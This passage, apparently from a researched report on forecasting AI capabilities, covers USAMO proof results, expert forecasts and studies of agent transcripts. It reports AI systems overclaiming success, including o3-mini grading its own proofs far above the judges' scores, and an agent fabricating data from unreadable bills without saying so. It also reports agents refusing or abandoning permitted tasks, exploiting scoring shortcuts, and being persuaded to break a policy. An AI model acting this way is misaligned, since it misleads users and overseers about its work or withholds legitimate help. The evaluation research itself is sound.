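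The first six rows of the table show the models in the original study, and the rest show models that Petrov and colleagues added later. Scores are averages over four attempts.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 4 | Total for all six problems (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
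| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |

The original six models averaged 1.4 points, or 3.4%. The best later model reached 30%, mostly by solving Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

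### What went wrong in the proofs

The judges recorded the first error in each failed proof. Most often it was a flaw in logic, such as an unjustified leap. Other proofs relied on an unproven assumption, followed a strategy that could not work, or contained a mistake in algebra. Models often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. They also called essential steps "trivial" and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find.

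Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, although in two attempts at Problem 2, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

A proof could be clearly written and still wrong. The judges found the proofs by o3-mini and o1-pro generally clear and logically presented, but o3-mini scored lowest of all the models and o1-pro tied for second lowest. Language models also graded the proofs poorly. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution and had it grade the proofs, it gave its own an average total of 19.5 points, while the judges had given them 0.9.

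At least one failure seems to have come from a habit learned in training. Developers often train models on problems with a short final answer, which the model puts in a box so that a program can check it. On Problem 5, QwQ found that all even numbers met the condition, then wrongly concluded that the answer had to be a single number and boxed 2.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. The AI critic Gary Marcus drew a similar lesson from the first results in an article titled *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*.

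### A near miss on Problem 2

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial with distinct, nonzero roots. Contestants had to prove that if every factor of a certain degree k with real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero, then the polynomial has a non-real root.

For example, the only quadratic factor of (x − 1)(x² + 1) with real coefficients is x² + 1, apart from constant multiples. Its x coefficient is zero, and its roots are not real. By contrast, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has only real roots, and its factor (x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2 has no zero coefficient.

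Chen (2025), in *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a proof by contradiction, which has four steps:

1. Assume that all the roots are real, and keep only k + 1 of them. The smaller polynomial with these roots still meets the conditions.
2. Leave out one root at a time to get k + 1 factors of degree k. Each has a zero coefficient, but never the first or the last, so there are only k − 1 places for it. Two of the factors must therefore have a zero in the same place.
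3. These two factors share all but one of their roots, so write them as S(x)(x + r) and S(x)(x + s), where r and s differ. If b_j is the coefficient of x^j in S, the shared zero means that r·b_j + b_(j−1) = 0 and s·b_j + b_(j−1) = 0. Subtracting gives (r − s)·b_j = 0. Both b_j and b_(j−1) must then be zero, so S has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. A polynomial whose roots are all real and different can't have two zero coefficients in a row. If it did, differentiating it enough times would give a polynomial with a repeated root at zero, but its derivatives must also have roots that are all different. This is the contradiction.

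One of Claude 3.7's attempts contained most of the third step. It took two factors that differed in one root, assumed that both had a zero coefficient in the same place, and subtracted them to show that a coefficient of their shared part was zero. To complete the proof, it had to explain why two factors must have a zero coefficient in the same place, and then use the result in step 4. Instead, it wrote that "continuing this logic" would make all the coefficients zero, which is impossible.

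Petrov and colleagues rightly use this attempt as an example of a logical error, because Claude draws a conclusion about all the coefficients from an argument that covers only one. Someone looking for signs of ability could also say, correctly, that Claude had found the central calculation in Chen's proof. Claude's average of 0.5 points on Problem 2, the highest of the 11 models, is weak evidence of this too.

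### The raw-material forecast

Burnham described his March forecast in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (August 2025). He recalled writing that models like o3-mini seemed to have much of the "raw material" for many of the USAMO problems, including Problem 2, and that minor improvements could probably enable them to solve those problems. By August, he knew that a model had solved Problem 2. His July article for Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, describes the March analysis more modestly, as o3-mini "showing some promise" on that problem.

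Neither account gives a probability or deadline, or lists the features of the attempts that persuaded him. He judged the attempts as a mathematician would, without a coding scheme like Schoenfeld's. But his judgment clearly did not come from the USAMO scores, since o3-mini had the lowest total in the table.

Later that spring, Burnham was less hopeful. In *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, he reported that no model he tried took the first step in Chen's proof, which he considered fairly standard. He sampled two of the best models dozens of times. He also asked them just to list useful observations about the problem, and they still missed the step. He concluded that the models lacked some of the basics of proof, perhaps because their training had rewarded short answers.

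Yet when he showed the step to o4-mini, it correctly explained why the step made sense. In *AlphaProof and the IMO*, he gave o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro a one-sentence hint containing the key idea for a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem that they had failed to solve in about a dozen attempts. o4-mini then wrote a valid proof, while Gemini made little use of the hint. Giving hints like these is a more precise test than reading a failed proof, because it can show whether a model lacks a single idea or much more.

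### What happened next

In May 2025, about two months after the contest, Google announced that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved Problem 2. In July, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification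 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

Over the first two to four months, Burnham's reading was the better forecast. He pointed out himself that the gold medals add less support than they seem to. On Chen's difficulty scale, Problem 2 rates 30, and the five IMO problems the models solved rate between 5 and 25. So Deep Think had already solved a harder problem in May, and the main achievement in July was solving five problems reliably.

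The phrase "many of these problems" was only partly right in that period. By the summer, models had solved three of the six USAMO problems. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved the same three and sometimes earned partial credit on the two hardest, although xAI did the grading.

It is harder to say whether the improvements were minor. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed to have matched the gold-medal result with the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing only the prompts and the software around it. If he is right, the model already had most of the ability it needed. But Google had trained Deep Think on data from AlphaProof, its specialised system for writing formal proofs. A few months before the IMO, a three-person team at OpenAI had set out to train a model to write proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math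 Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Petrov and colleagues might call such work a substantial advance. They also set no date, so the events of 2025 do not strictly contradict them.

Neither reading predicted the results of 2026. Burnham had claimed only that models could soon combine familiar techniques, which is far from proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. The mathematician Daniel Litt was also cautious. In July 2025 he listed obstacles to high-quality research by AI, including long-term planning and unclear rewards (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought some or all of them might soon be overcome but warned against reading too much into recent progress.

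### Hindsight and the trend line

Burnham's forecast is of interest now because it came true, which makes it weak evidence for his method. If ten commentators each had an independent one in five chance of making a hopeful forecast that proved right by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. One person's work can also be quoted selectively. Someone who quoted only Burnham's later post about the missing first step could present him as a sceptic.

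A forecaster might have done as well without reading any proofs, by looking at which tests models had already mastered. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* includes a statement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who ordered four mathematics tests by how long a problem takes top humans: about 0.1 minutes for the first, 1 for the second, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. By early 2025 models were doing well on the first three, so the IMO was the obvious next step. But Wei presented this sequence after his company's success, and it doesn't give a date for the next step, so hindsight can make the trend, too, look more predictive than it was.

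Better evidence was available before the event. AlphaProof and a companion geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. One LessWrong user had publicly bet on the outcome in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Models also scored far better on problems that needed only a numerical answer. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini, with tools, got 32% on a very hard test of this kind but was still poor at competition proofs. A forecaster could have concluded from the scores alone that the models knew plenty of mathematics and would improve once developers trained them to write proofs.

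A trend predicts how many problems models will solve but not which ones, so reading the attempts could still help. The 2025 USAMO had two problems of medium difficulty, Problems 2 and 5. Burnham recalls including Problem 2 in his forecast, and models solved it first. This is slight support, because a coin toss would have picked the right one half the time and he had said "many" problems. A proper test would require readers to rate how close each model came on dozens of unsolved problems. Other researchers could then check whether the next models solved the highest-rated ones first, after adjusting for the problems' difficulty and any partial credit.

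### Epoch AI's later forecasts

In its review of Grok 4, Epoch AI tried to find new abilities "before they show up in headline numbers", as a leading indicator should. It later published a similar review, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The models' developers paid for both reviews, but Epoch AI kept control of the content. The two reviews and Burnham's article from before the 2025 IMO make it possible to check several more forecasts.

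| Forecast in summer 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems at the 2025 IMO | Two models solved five |
| 5% chance that a language model would solve the third or sixth problem, or show real creativity | Two models solved the third |
| Language models would probably not solve geometry problems with more human-like spatial reasoning | Google's model solved the IMO geometry problem mostly with general geometric arguments |
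| Models would soon solve easy and medium olympiad problems more reliably | The public version of Deep Think scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, by Google's own grading |

The first two forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, where lower is better. If "three problems" means at least three, they score 0.16 and 0.90, an average of 0.53. Giving both events a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill, and Burnham was unlucky with the second because the third problem, usually one of the hardest, was only moderately difficult that year. Still, he expected too little both times, so his success in March does not show that reading attempts made him generally accurate.

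The forecast about geometry is the most relevant to resemblance to human experts. Earlier models usually turned a geometry problem into coordinates and worked through long equations. One problem from the 2025 AIME involves rotating the curve y = x² − 4 by 60 degrees about the origin and finding where the original and rotated curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Most models derived the equation 3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0 and solved it. A person might notice that, for this curve, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The crossing point lies on that line, which leaves only x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. Deep Think was the first model Epoch AI had seen take an approach more like the person's.

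But this more human style made no difference to the score at the IMO. OpenAI's model solved that year's geometry problem entirely with coordinates and also got full marks. The style may not reflect deeper understanding either, since Epoch AI suggests that Google might have trained Deep Think on the output of its specialised geometry program, which works with the same concepts as human solvers.

A harder problem, from the 2024 IMO, asks about functions that obey an unusual rule, and only 1% of contestants got full marks. Deep Think failed all ten of its attempts, although Epoch AI describes its approach of building up simple results and combining them as very human. It proved some of the standard results but got no further, and it often invented citations to support false ones. AlphaProof had solved the problem in 2024 by working through a very long list of separate cases, which Burnham thought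 no person would want to read or write. Ranking the two systems by how closely they worked like a mathematician would have wrongly put Deep Think ahead of AlphaProof on this problem.

The reviewers' main doubt was about creativity, and here too a human standard was a poor guide to which problems would be difficult for a model. The people who wrote the hard problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one needed. Deep Think did worse on problems rated as needing more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or precision (−0.24), but the correlation for creativity was only −0.09. Epoch AI's explanation is that a model trained on enough mathematics can sometimes reproduce an idea that a person would have to come up with independently.

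Burnham's favourite test of creativity was another 2024 IMO problem, in which a snail has to cross a grid of hidden monsters. It requires almost no mathematical knowledge, and Grok 4 and Deep Think each failed it in all ten attempts. In his Grok 4 review, he wrote that once AI began solving problems like this, he would expect more breakthroughs in mathematics and science. The perfect IMO scores came four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the order he would have predicted. But different companies' systems achieved the two results, and a high IMO score need not involve much creativity. Testing his prediction would have required giving each new model fresh problems like the snail one and recording whether success on them came before success in research.

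## Reading the transcripts of agents at work

A judge can read a failed proof in a few minutes, but an agent's transcript is far longer and also records failed commands, requests for help and stretches in which the agent did nothing useful. Reviewers have found that low scores often have causes other than a lack of skill. Some have also begun to compare agents' steps with those of people doing the same job.

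### Refusing, giving up and ignoring the format

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the full account of the 6,390 attempts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Agents based on nine models from two developers each attempted all 71 exercises ten times, trying to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, and UK AISI calls them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, in order of release. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

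In about 30% of its attempts, B4 did almost nothing except refuse. About 95% of its messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually sent them through the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

Other models started work and then gave up. On ten exercises that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 used between 20 and 60% of their messages to declare the task impossible, ask the user for information or tell the user what to do. Models also ignored the required format, which called for a tool request in every message. Two agents included one less than half the time, according to the AI Security Institute's summary.

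A1, B2 and B3, the models that gave up often, also wrote the most visible plans. They tended to produce long messages with bulleted recaps and plans, and their typical message had nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. Long messages became more common as an attempt went on, and tool requests became rarer where long messages appeared. More than three-quarters of the messages from B5, one of the two newest models, contained only tool requests. An evaluator who took bulleted plans as a sign of good decomposition would have ranked some of the older, weaker models above B5. But B5 may have planned in its separate reasoning, which these counts left out.

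### What a low success rate implies

Suppose a model refuses a share r of its attempts and succeeds in a share q of the rest. Its overall success rate is then

s = (1 − r) × q

A model that refuses 30% of tasks and scores 28% overall has solved 40% of the tasks it attempted. If it refused at random, 40% is a fair estimate of its ability. If it refused only tasks it could not have solved, its ability is 28%, and if it could have solved all the tasks it refused, 58%. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these cases applies. UK AISI therefore says that it could not judge B4's ability on tasks the model never tried, and that it does not know how much fixing these faults would have raised any model's score.

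Refusals matter for forecasting because a developer can usually remove them faster than it can teach a new skill. Someone who knew how often B4 had refused would have had reason to expect a sudden improvement from its next version, or even from a reworded prompt. They would not have needed to compare B4's methods with an expert's to see this.

Giving up is harder to interpret, because an agent may stop because it lacks persistence or because it has run out of ideas. The software urged agents to continue whenever they sent a message without a tool request. B1, B2 and B3 received many of these prompts, so simple encouragement was evidently not enough. UK AISI thinks better wording might help.

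Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a reference answer that broke the policy. On average, the models were expected to solve 20.8% of all the tasks on all five of five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the tasks without such faults.

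These figures imply that the excluded tasks had an average score under 2%. A score that low could mean that the tasks were impossible or just very hard, so the result depends on the researchers' judgment that the tasks were faulty. The language models that first flagged the tasks had no information about whether the agent had passed, and Kirgis and colleagues then checked each task by hand.

### How evaluators build and check a transcript review

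Few organisations can afford to have people read thousands of transcripts, so evaluators use language models to search for particular behaviours. UK AISI had GPT-4.1 check each message separately for a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. This was more reliable than showing it a whole transcript. But staff only spot-checked the results and acknowledge that a statistical check would have been better.

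Newer guidance is stricter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois et al., 2026) proposes a standard procedure with worked examples. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, contributed to the paper. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the procedure as starting with preparing the logs, then repeatedly designing and testing a "scanner", the program that searches them.

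Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for such work. An evaluator should first decide what the analysis is for, because this determines which mistakes matter. A scanner that looks for agents deleting databases must not miss any cases, but it can raise some false alarms, since people can check the few cases it flags. A scanner for a marker expected to accompany success must avoid both kinds of error, since either can distort the comparison.

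The evaluator should then make sure that the logs are complete and include the instructions the agent received, because nobody can tell whether it broke the rules without them. Next, the evaluator writes exact criteria for the behaviour and compares the scanner's labels with human labels, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the criteria.

In the last step, the evaluator measures how the behaviour relates to success. If 30% of the runs in which an agent wrote tests succeeded, compared with 20% of the other runs, writing tests is associated with a success rate 1.5 times as high. With enough runs, the evaluator should adjust this ratio for differences between tasks and models. Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that the behaviour caused the success unless someone has run an experiment. Their procedure covers only the first of the four tests for a marker, whether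 it tracks outcomes.

Evaluators also need to know whether an agent passed a test by doing the task as intended. Some agents have passed by finding published answers or exploiting mistakes in the scoring. CAISI (2025) warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are also better at finding such shortcuts. Shortcuts can also make a good marker, such as care, look useless. If careful agents attempt a hard task honestly and fail while careless ones pass it by a shortcut, care will appear to be associated with failure.

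Kirgis and colleagues also used transcripts to look for weaknesses that scores had missed. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the airline tasks, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. Kirgis and colleagues expect that such a model would do much worse with real customers, who would push for exceptions more often. This specific forecast adds information that the score lacks, but they did not test it on real customers.

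### An agent and an emergency physician

In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) tested an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a medical training simulation. The agent could question a virtual patient, order tests and give treatment while the patient's condition changed in real time. It played each of four cases 60 times. Meincke and colleagues compared the agent's results with 14,691 sessions by medical students, and its actions with those of one experienced emergency physician, who played each case once.

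| | Agent | Students | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar at home: completed | 100% | 95% | Yes |
| Low blood sugar at home: steps | 12.7 | Not available | 6 |
| Pneumonia: completed | 88% | 78% | Yes |
| Pneumonia: correct diagnosis | 55% | 94% | Yes |
| Pneumonia: steps | 31.2 | Not available | 31 |
| Three emergency cases: completed | 95% | 89% | Two of three |
| Three emergency cases: recommended conversation with the patient | 22% | 62% | Not reported |

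The agent did better than the students at stabilising patients, and Meincke and colleagues say it closely matched most of the physician's actions. In the pneumonia case, both gave oxygen before fluids and medicines and took almost the same number of steps. But the physician talked to the patient first, while the agent usually began with treatment. In many runs, the agent recognised the pneumonia but diagnosed sepsis, arguing that it fitted the symptoms better.

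The physician's session is a weak standard for judging how closely an agent's work resembles an expert's. In the heart failure case, the physician ran out of time, probably because the software was unfamiliar, so an agent that imitated that session exactly would have failed. A single session also can't show how much skilled physicians differ from one another.

Even the agent's own runs of the same case did not closely resemble one another. In the three emergency cases, two runs of the same case shared 69 to 76% of the actions that appeared in either. The order varied more. A typical run needed about five changes to make its first ten actions match the most common sequence, and only 3 to 8% of runs matched it exactly. An evaluator who found an unusual order in one transcript would have learned little about the agent's skill.

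Meincke and colleagues also examined whether the agent gathered information sensibly, which can be judged without comparing it to an expert. They asked it at intervals how likely it thought each of four diagnoses was. In the longer sessions, its estimate for the right diagnosis moved by an average of 14.9 percentage points over the first two steps and 6.2 points over the sixth and seventh. They interpret this as a sign that it ordered the most informative tests first. But estimates tend to settle as evidence accumulates, even when the tests come in no particular order. A stronger test would compare the agent's sequence with the same tests in random order.

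### Office work by people and by agents

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and people in several occupations. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a logo. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands based on different models. The researchers recorded everyone's actions and screens, split the recordings wherever the screen changed greatly, and used a language model to merge related pieces into steps and name the purpose of each step. They then matched the steps of one worker with those of another.

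| Pair compared | Steps in common |
|---|---|
| Two people working without AI | 84.0% |
| A person and an agent | 83.0% |
| A person who handed the whole task to AI, and one working without it | 40.3% |
| Finer steps: an agent and a person who used programming tools | 34.9% |
| Finer steps: an agent and a person who used other tools | 7.1% |

Agents resembled people in their broad steps about as closely as people resembled each other, and 99.8% of the matching steps came in the same order. Yet the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. Both groups followed the same instructions, which may explain much of the overlap. Someone told to clean data, analyse it and present it on slides will probably do those things in that order, even if they do them badly.

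The resemblance largely disappeared in the finer steps, so any figure for process resemblance depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. Agents wrote programs for 93.8% of their work, even when designing a logo or making slides, while people mostly used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. Writing programs was no disadvantage on tasks that suited it, and agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed.

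In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the images, so it invented plausible numbers and entered them without mentioning the problem. The step names often hid such behaviour because they tended to repeat the user's instructions. In a step called "extracting data from five receipts", the agent could have made up all five entries. An evaluator who matched these names with a person's would have counted the step as one that both had done.

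Wang, Shao and colleagues also gave an agent a description of how people had done the bill task. The agent then viewed the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. A similar description made no difference on a data analysis task, because the agent could not navigate to the files. It probably already knew the right steps but could not carry them out. These are single examples, but in the second one a good plan would have been a poor predictor of success.

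*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scored agents against checklists of recommended steps for research questions. On one question about a motor race, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the steps but chose the wrong drivers and failed. GPT-4.1 succeeded with a score of 84. It lost points for adding up the result without a calculator, much as an experienced doctor loses points for skipping questions the diagnosis does not need.

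On 15 other questions, o3-mini scored 44 for process and answered six correctly, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 70 and got five right. The results give little reason to use the checklist to predict accuracy. Gritta and colleagues value it mainly as a safeguard in critical work, where a skipped check matters even if the answer is right.

### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that scores problem decomposition. A language model reads a web-browsing agent's reasoning and scores it from 1, for no attempt to divide the task, to 4, for detailed steps covering the whole task. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of 30 transcripts, compared with 0.39 for its backtracking scores.

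People and software can therefore agree fairly well on whether an agent has written a good breakdown, but the criteria don't cover whether the agent followed it. Ou and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples. A model trained on the best 13% succeeded in 8.7% of web tasks, compared with 7.8% for one trained on all of them. This gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, and they didn't select examples on decomposition alone.

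In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared agents' plans with their actions. They had three models write a plan and then work as usual, choosing one action at a time. A program checked whether the actions covered every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. In tests of web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks, agents kept to 12 to 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the test. They kept to more of their plans on a second set of web tasks.

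This standard is demanding because an agent that carries out each step in its place with a probability of 0.76 will complete only about a quarter of five-step plans (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). Longer plans failed more often, as expected. Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard. On 100 household runs, two people agreed with each other only slightly more than the program agreed with them, and all the agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.31 to 0.35). Leaving a plan can also be sensible, as it was for some of the skilled software designers who pursued difficulties as they arose.

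Whether the plans helped is more important. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For the last column, the surrounding software enforced the decomposition by having one copy of the model divide the problem into subgoals, other copies work on them, and the first copy combine the results.

| Model | Plans carried out in order | Solved without a written plan | Solved with a written plan | Solved with enforced decomposition |
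|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

Writing a plan made little difference for two of the models and helped the third somewhat. Enforced decomposition helped all three, and the weakest gained the most. It also beat making several complete attempts and picking the best, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But on one of the web-browsing tests, each model solved fewer tasks with enforced decomposition than with any of the other three arrangements that Oota and colleagues tried. Whether it helped depended more on the kind of task than on the model.

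When the models chose an arrangement for each task themselves, they did worse than the best single arrangement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. Schoenfeld thought such decisions were what distinguished mathematicians from students.

Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of the plans for household tasks from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's fixed plans led to success 55% of the time and its plans with subgoals 85% of the time, though their ratings were almost the same, at 2.75 and 2.72. Within each kind of plan, rated quality explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which makes a correlation harder to detect and also means that a high rating was too common to be of much use to an evaluator.

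### Successful and failed programming runs

No single signal in *AgentLens* reliably separated passing programming runs from failing ones. Keeping to a plan was not a consistent sign of success in Oota and colleagues' study either. On SWE-bench, the study's three models ranked in the same order for carrying out their plans as for solving problems with them. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and they did not match elsewhere. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B kept to fewer of its plans than DeepSeek-V4 but succeeded more often.

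Much of the recent work on agents' mistakes covers only failed runs. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked the critical step in 170 failures and built a tool that finds it automatically. Such work helps explain why an agent failed, but it can't show which behaviours separate failure from success. If agents skipped the documentation in 60% of failed runs, they might have skipped it in 60% of successful ones too.

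The labels "success" and "failure" are unreliable. To assemble a collection of agents' programming failures, *TrajAudit* (2026) started with 500 candidate runs, then removed 88 because the task was ambiguous and another 48 because the tests checked for things not mentioned in the task. For successes, Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

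Such errors make a useful marker look weaker. Suppose the marker appears in 60% of sound runs and 40% of unsound ones. If 27% of the runs marked as failures were sound, the share that *TrajAudit* removed, the marker would appear in about 45% of "failures", and the difference would shrink from 20 points to 15. Unsound runs marked as successes would shrink it further.

*AgentLens* and *DeployBench* looked at behaviours that an evaluator can observe without knowing whether they worked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) proposes a more exact measure for agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers find the point at which an agent first has a complete solution, reconstruct the state of the computer at that moment, and run the official test on it. They can then compare the agent's verdict with the test result and see whether the agent repairs a wrong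 solution. An agent that checks often but approves everything would score well on a count of checks and badly on this measure. The measure needs an official test, so it can't replace one, but evaluators could track it across versions of an agent to see whether the agent's checking becomes more reliable before its success rate improves.

### What a lack of revision would forecast

Suppose an evaluator reads an agent's transcripts from a set of research tasks and finds that it always hands in its first draft. The expert designers Jeffries and colleagues studied went over their work several times, so the evaluator might naturally predict that the agent will do much better once it learns to revise.

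How easily this weakness can be fixed depends on why the agent stops at a first draft. If nobody asked for a second, a new instruction might remove the weakness as quickly as a refusal. But an agent that can't tell which of two reports is better has little to gain from writing another, because it may keep the worse one or make the better one worse.

How well a model judges finished work may therefore be a better leading indicator than how many drafts it writes. An evaluator could show each new model pairs of reports that experts had already ranked and count how often it chose the better one, even if it could not yet write a good report. If good judgment does come before good writing, then among models with equal benchmark scores, those that chose well should have the successors that improve most at writing reports.

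## Partial progress as an alternative early signal

An evaluator can look for early signs of skill without asking whether an agent works like an expert, by dividing the task into stages and scoring the agent on whether it gets the right result at each one. This score can rise while the agent still fails every full attempt, and the agent can't raise it just by sounding careful.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods of this kind to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as spreading copies of themselves. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may still be dangerous, but a tester would need 1,000 attempts on average to see one success. Both methods estimate such low success rates from more frequent events.

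### Milestone scoring

In milestone scoring, the evaluator lists the stages that an agent must complete in order. They start the agent many times at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and record how often it completes that stage. The estimate is the product of these rates:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

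Suppose a task has four stages and an agent completes each of them 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. In 100 full attempts, the evaluator has a 44% chance of seeing no successes, whereas 100 runs of each stage should produce about 30 successes per stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the random error in each estimate. In this example, the typical error is about 0.25 percentage points for the milestone estimate, which multiplies the four stage success rates, and 0.9 points for the estimate from full attempts.

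The method produces an estimate even when the agent never completes a stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses "Implement paper", a task with four milestones from the DeepMind tests. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues assumed beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was probably below 1 in 2,700.

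Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper limit of only about 1 in 12 under the same assumption. The much lower figure comes from multiplying four small numbers, which is justified only if the agent has to pass all four stages and its chances are the same whether it starts from a prepared position or gets there by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that they may not be the same. A prepared position may contain fewer mistakes than the agent would have made, but an agent that did the earlier work itself may have learned something useful from it.

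### Counting an expert's help in bits

Phuong and colleagues designed expert best-of-N for tasks that a model could not solve even with milestones. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them by how probable the model considered them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks number i on the list, the help counts as

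log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

Picking the first continuation adds 1 bit to the total, the second adds 2.6 and the third adds 3.6. The estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is 2 to the power of minus the total. If the expert picks the first, first, third and second continuations in a four-step task, the total is 8.2 bits and the estimate is ½ × ½ × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

Unlike milestone scoring, this method doesn't need a list of stages. But an expert has to recognise progress, so the method partly brings back the judgment of process that scoring by results was supposed to replace. An expert might pass over a continuation because it looked unfamiliar, even though it would have worked.

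### How the estimates compared with measured success

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes solve, so they could measure the true success rates. They ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 runs of each milestone. For expert best-of-N, they made three assisted attempts per task, with 16 continuations at each step, and left out attempts that failed.

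| Task | Milestones | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a number and keep doubling it | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 2 | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 2 | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 5 | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Program a number sequence and use its output | 3 | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
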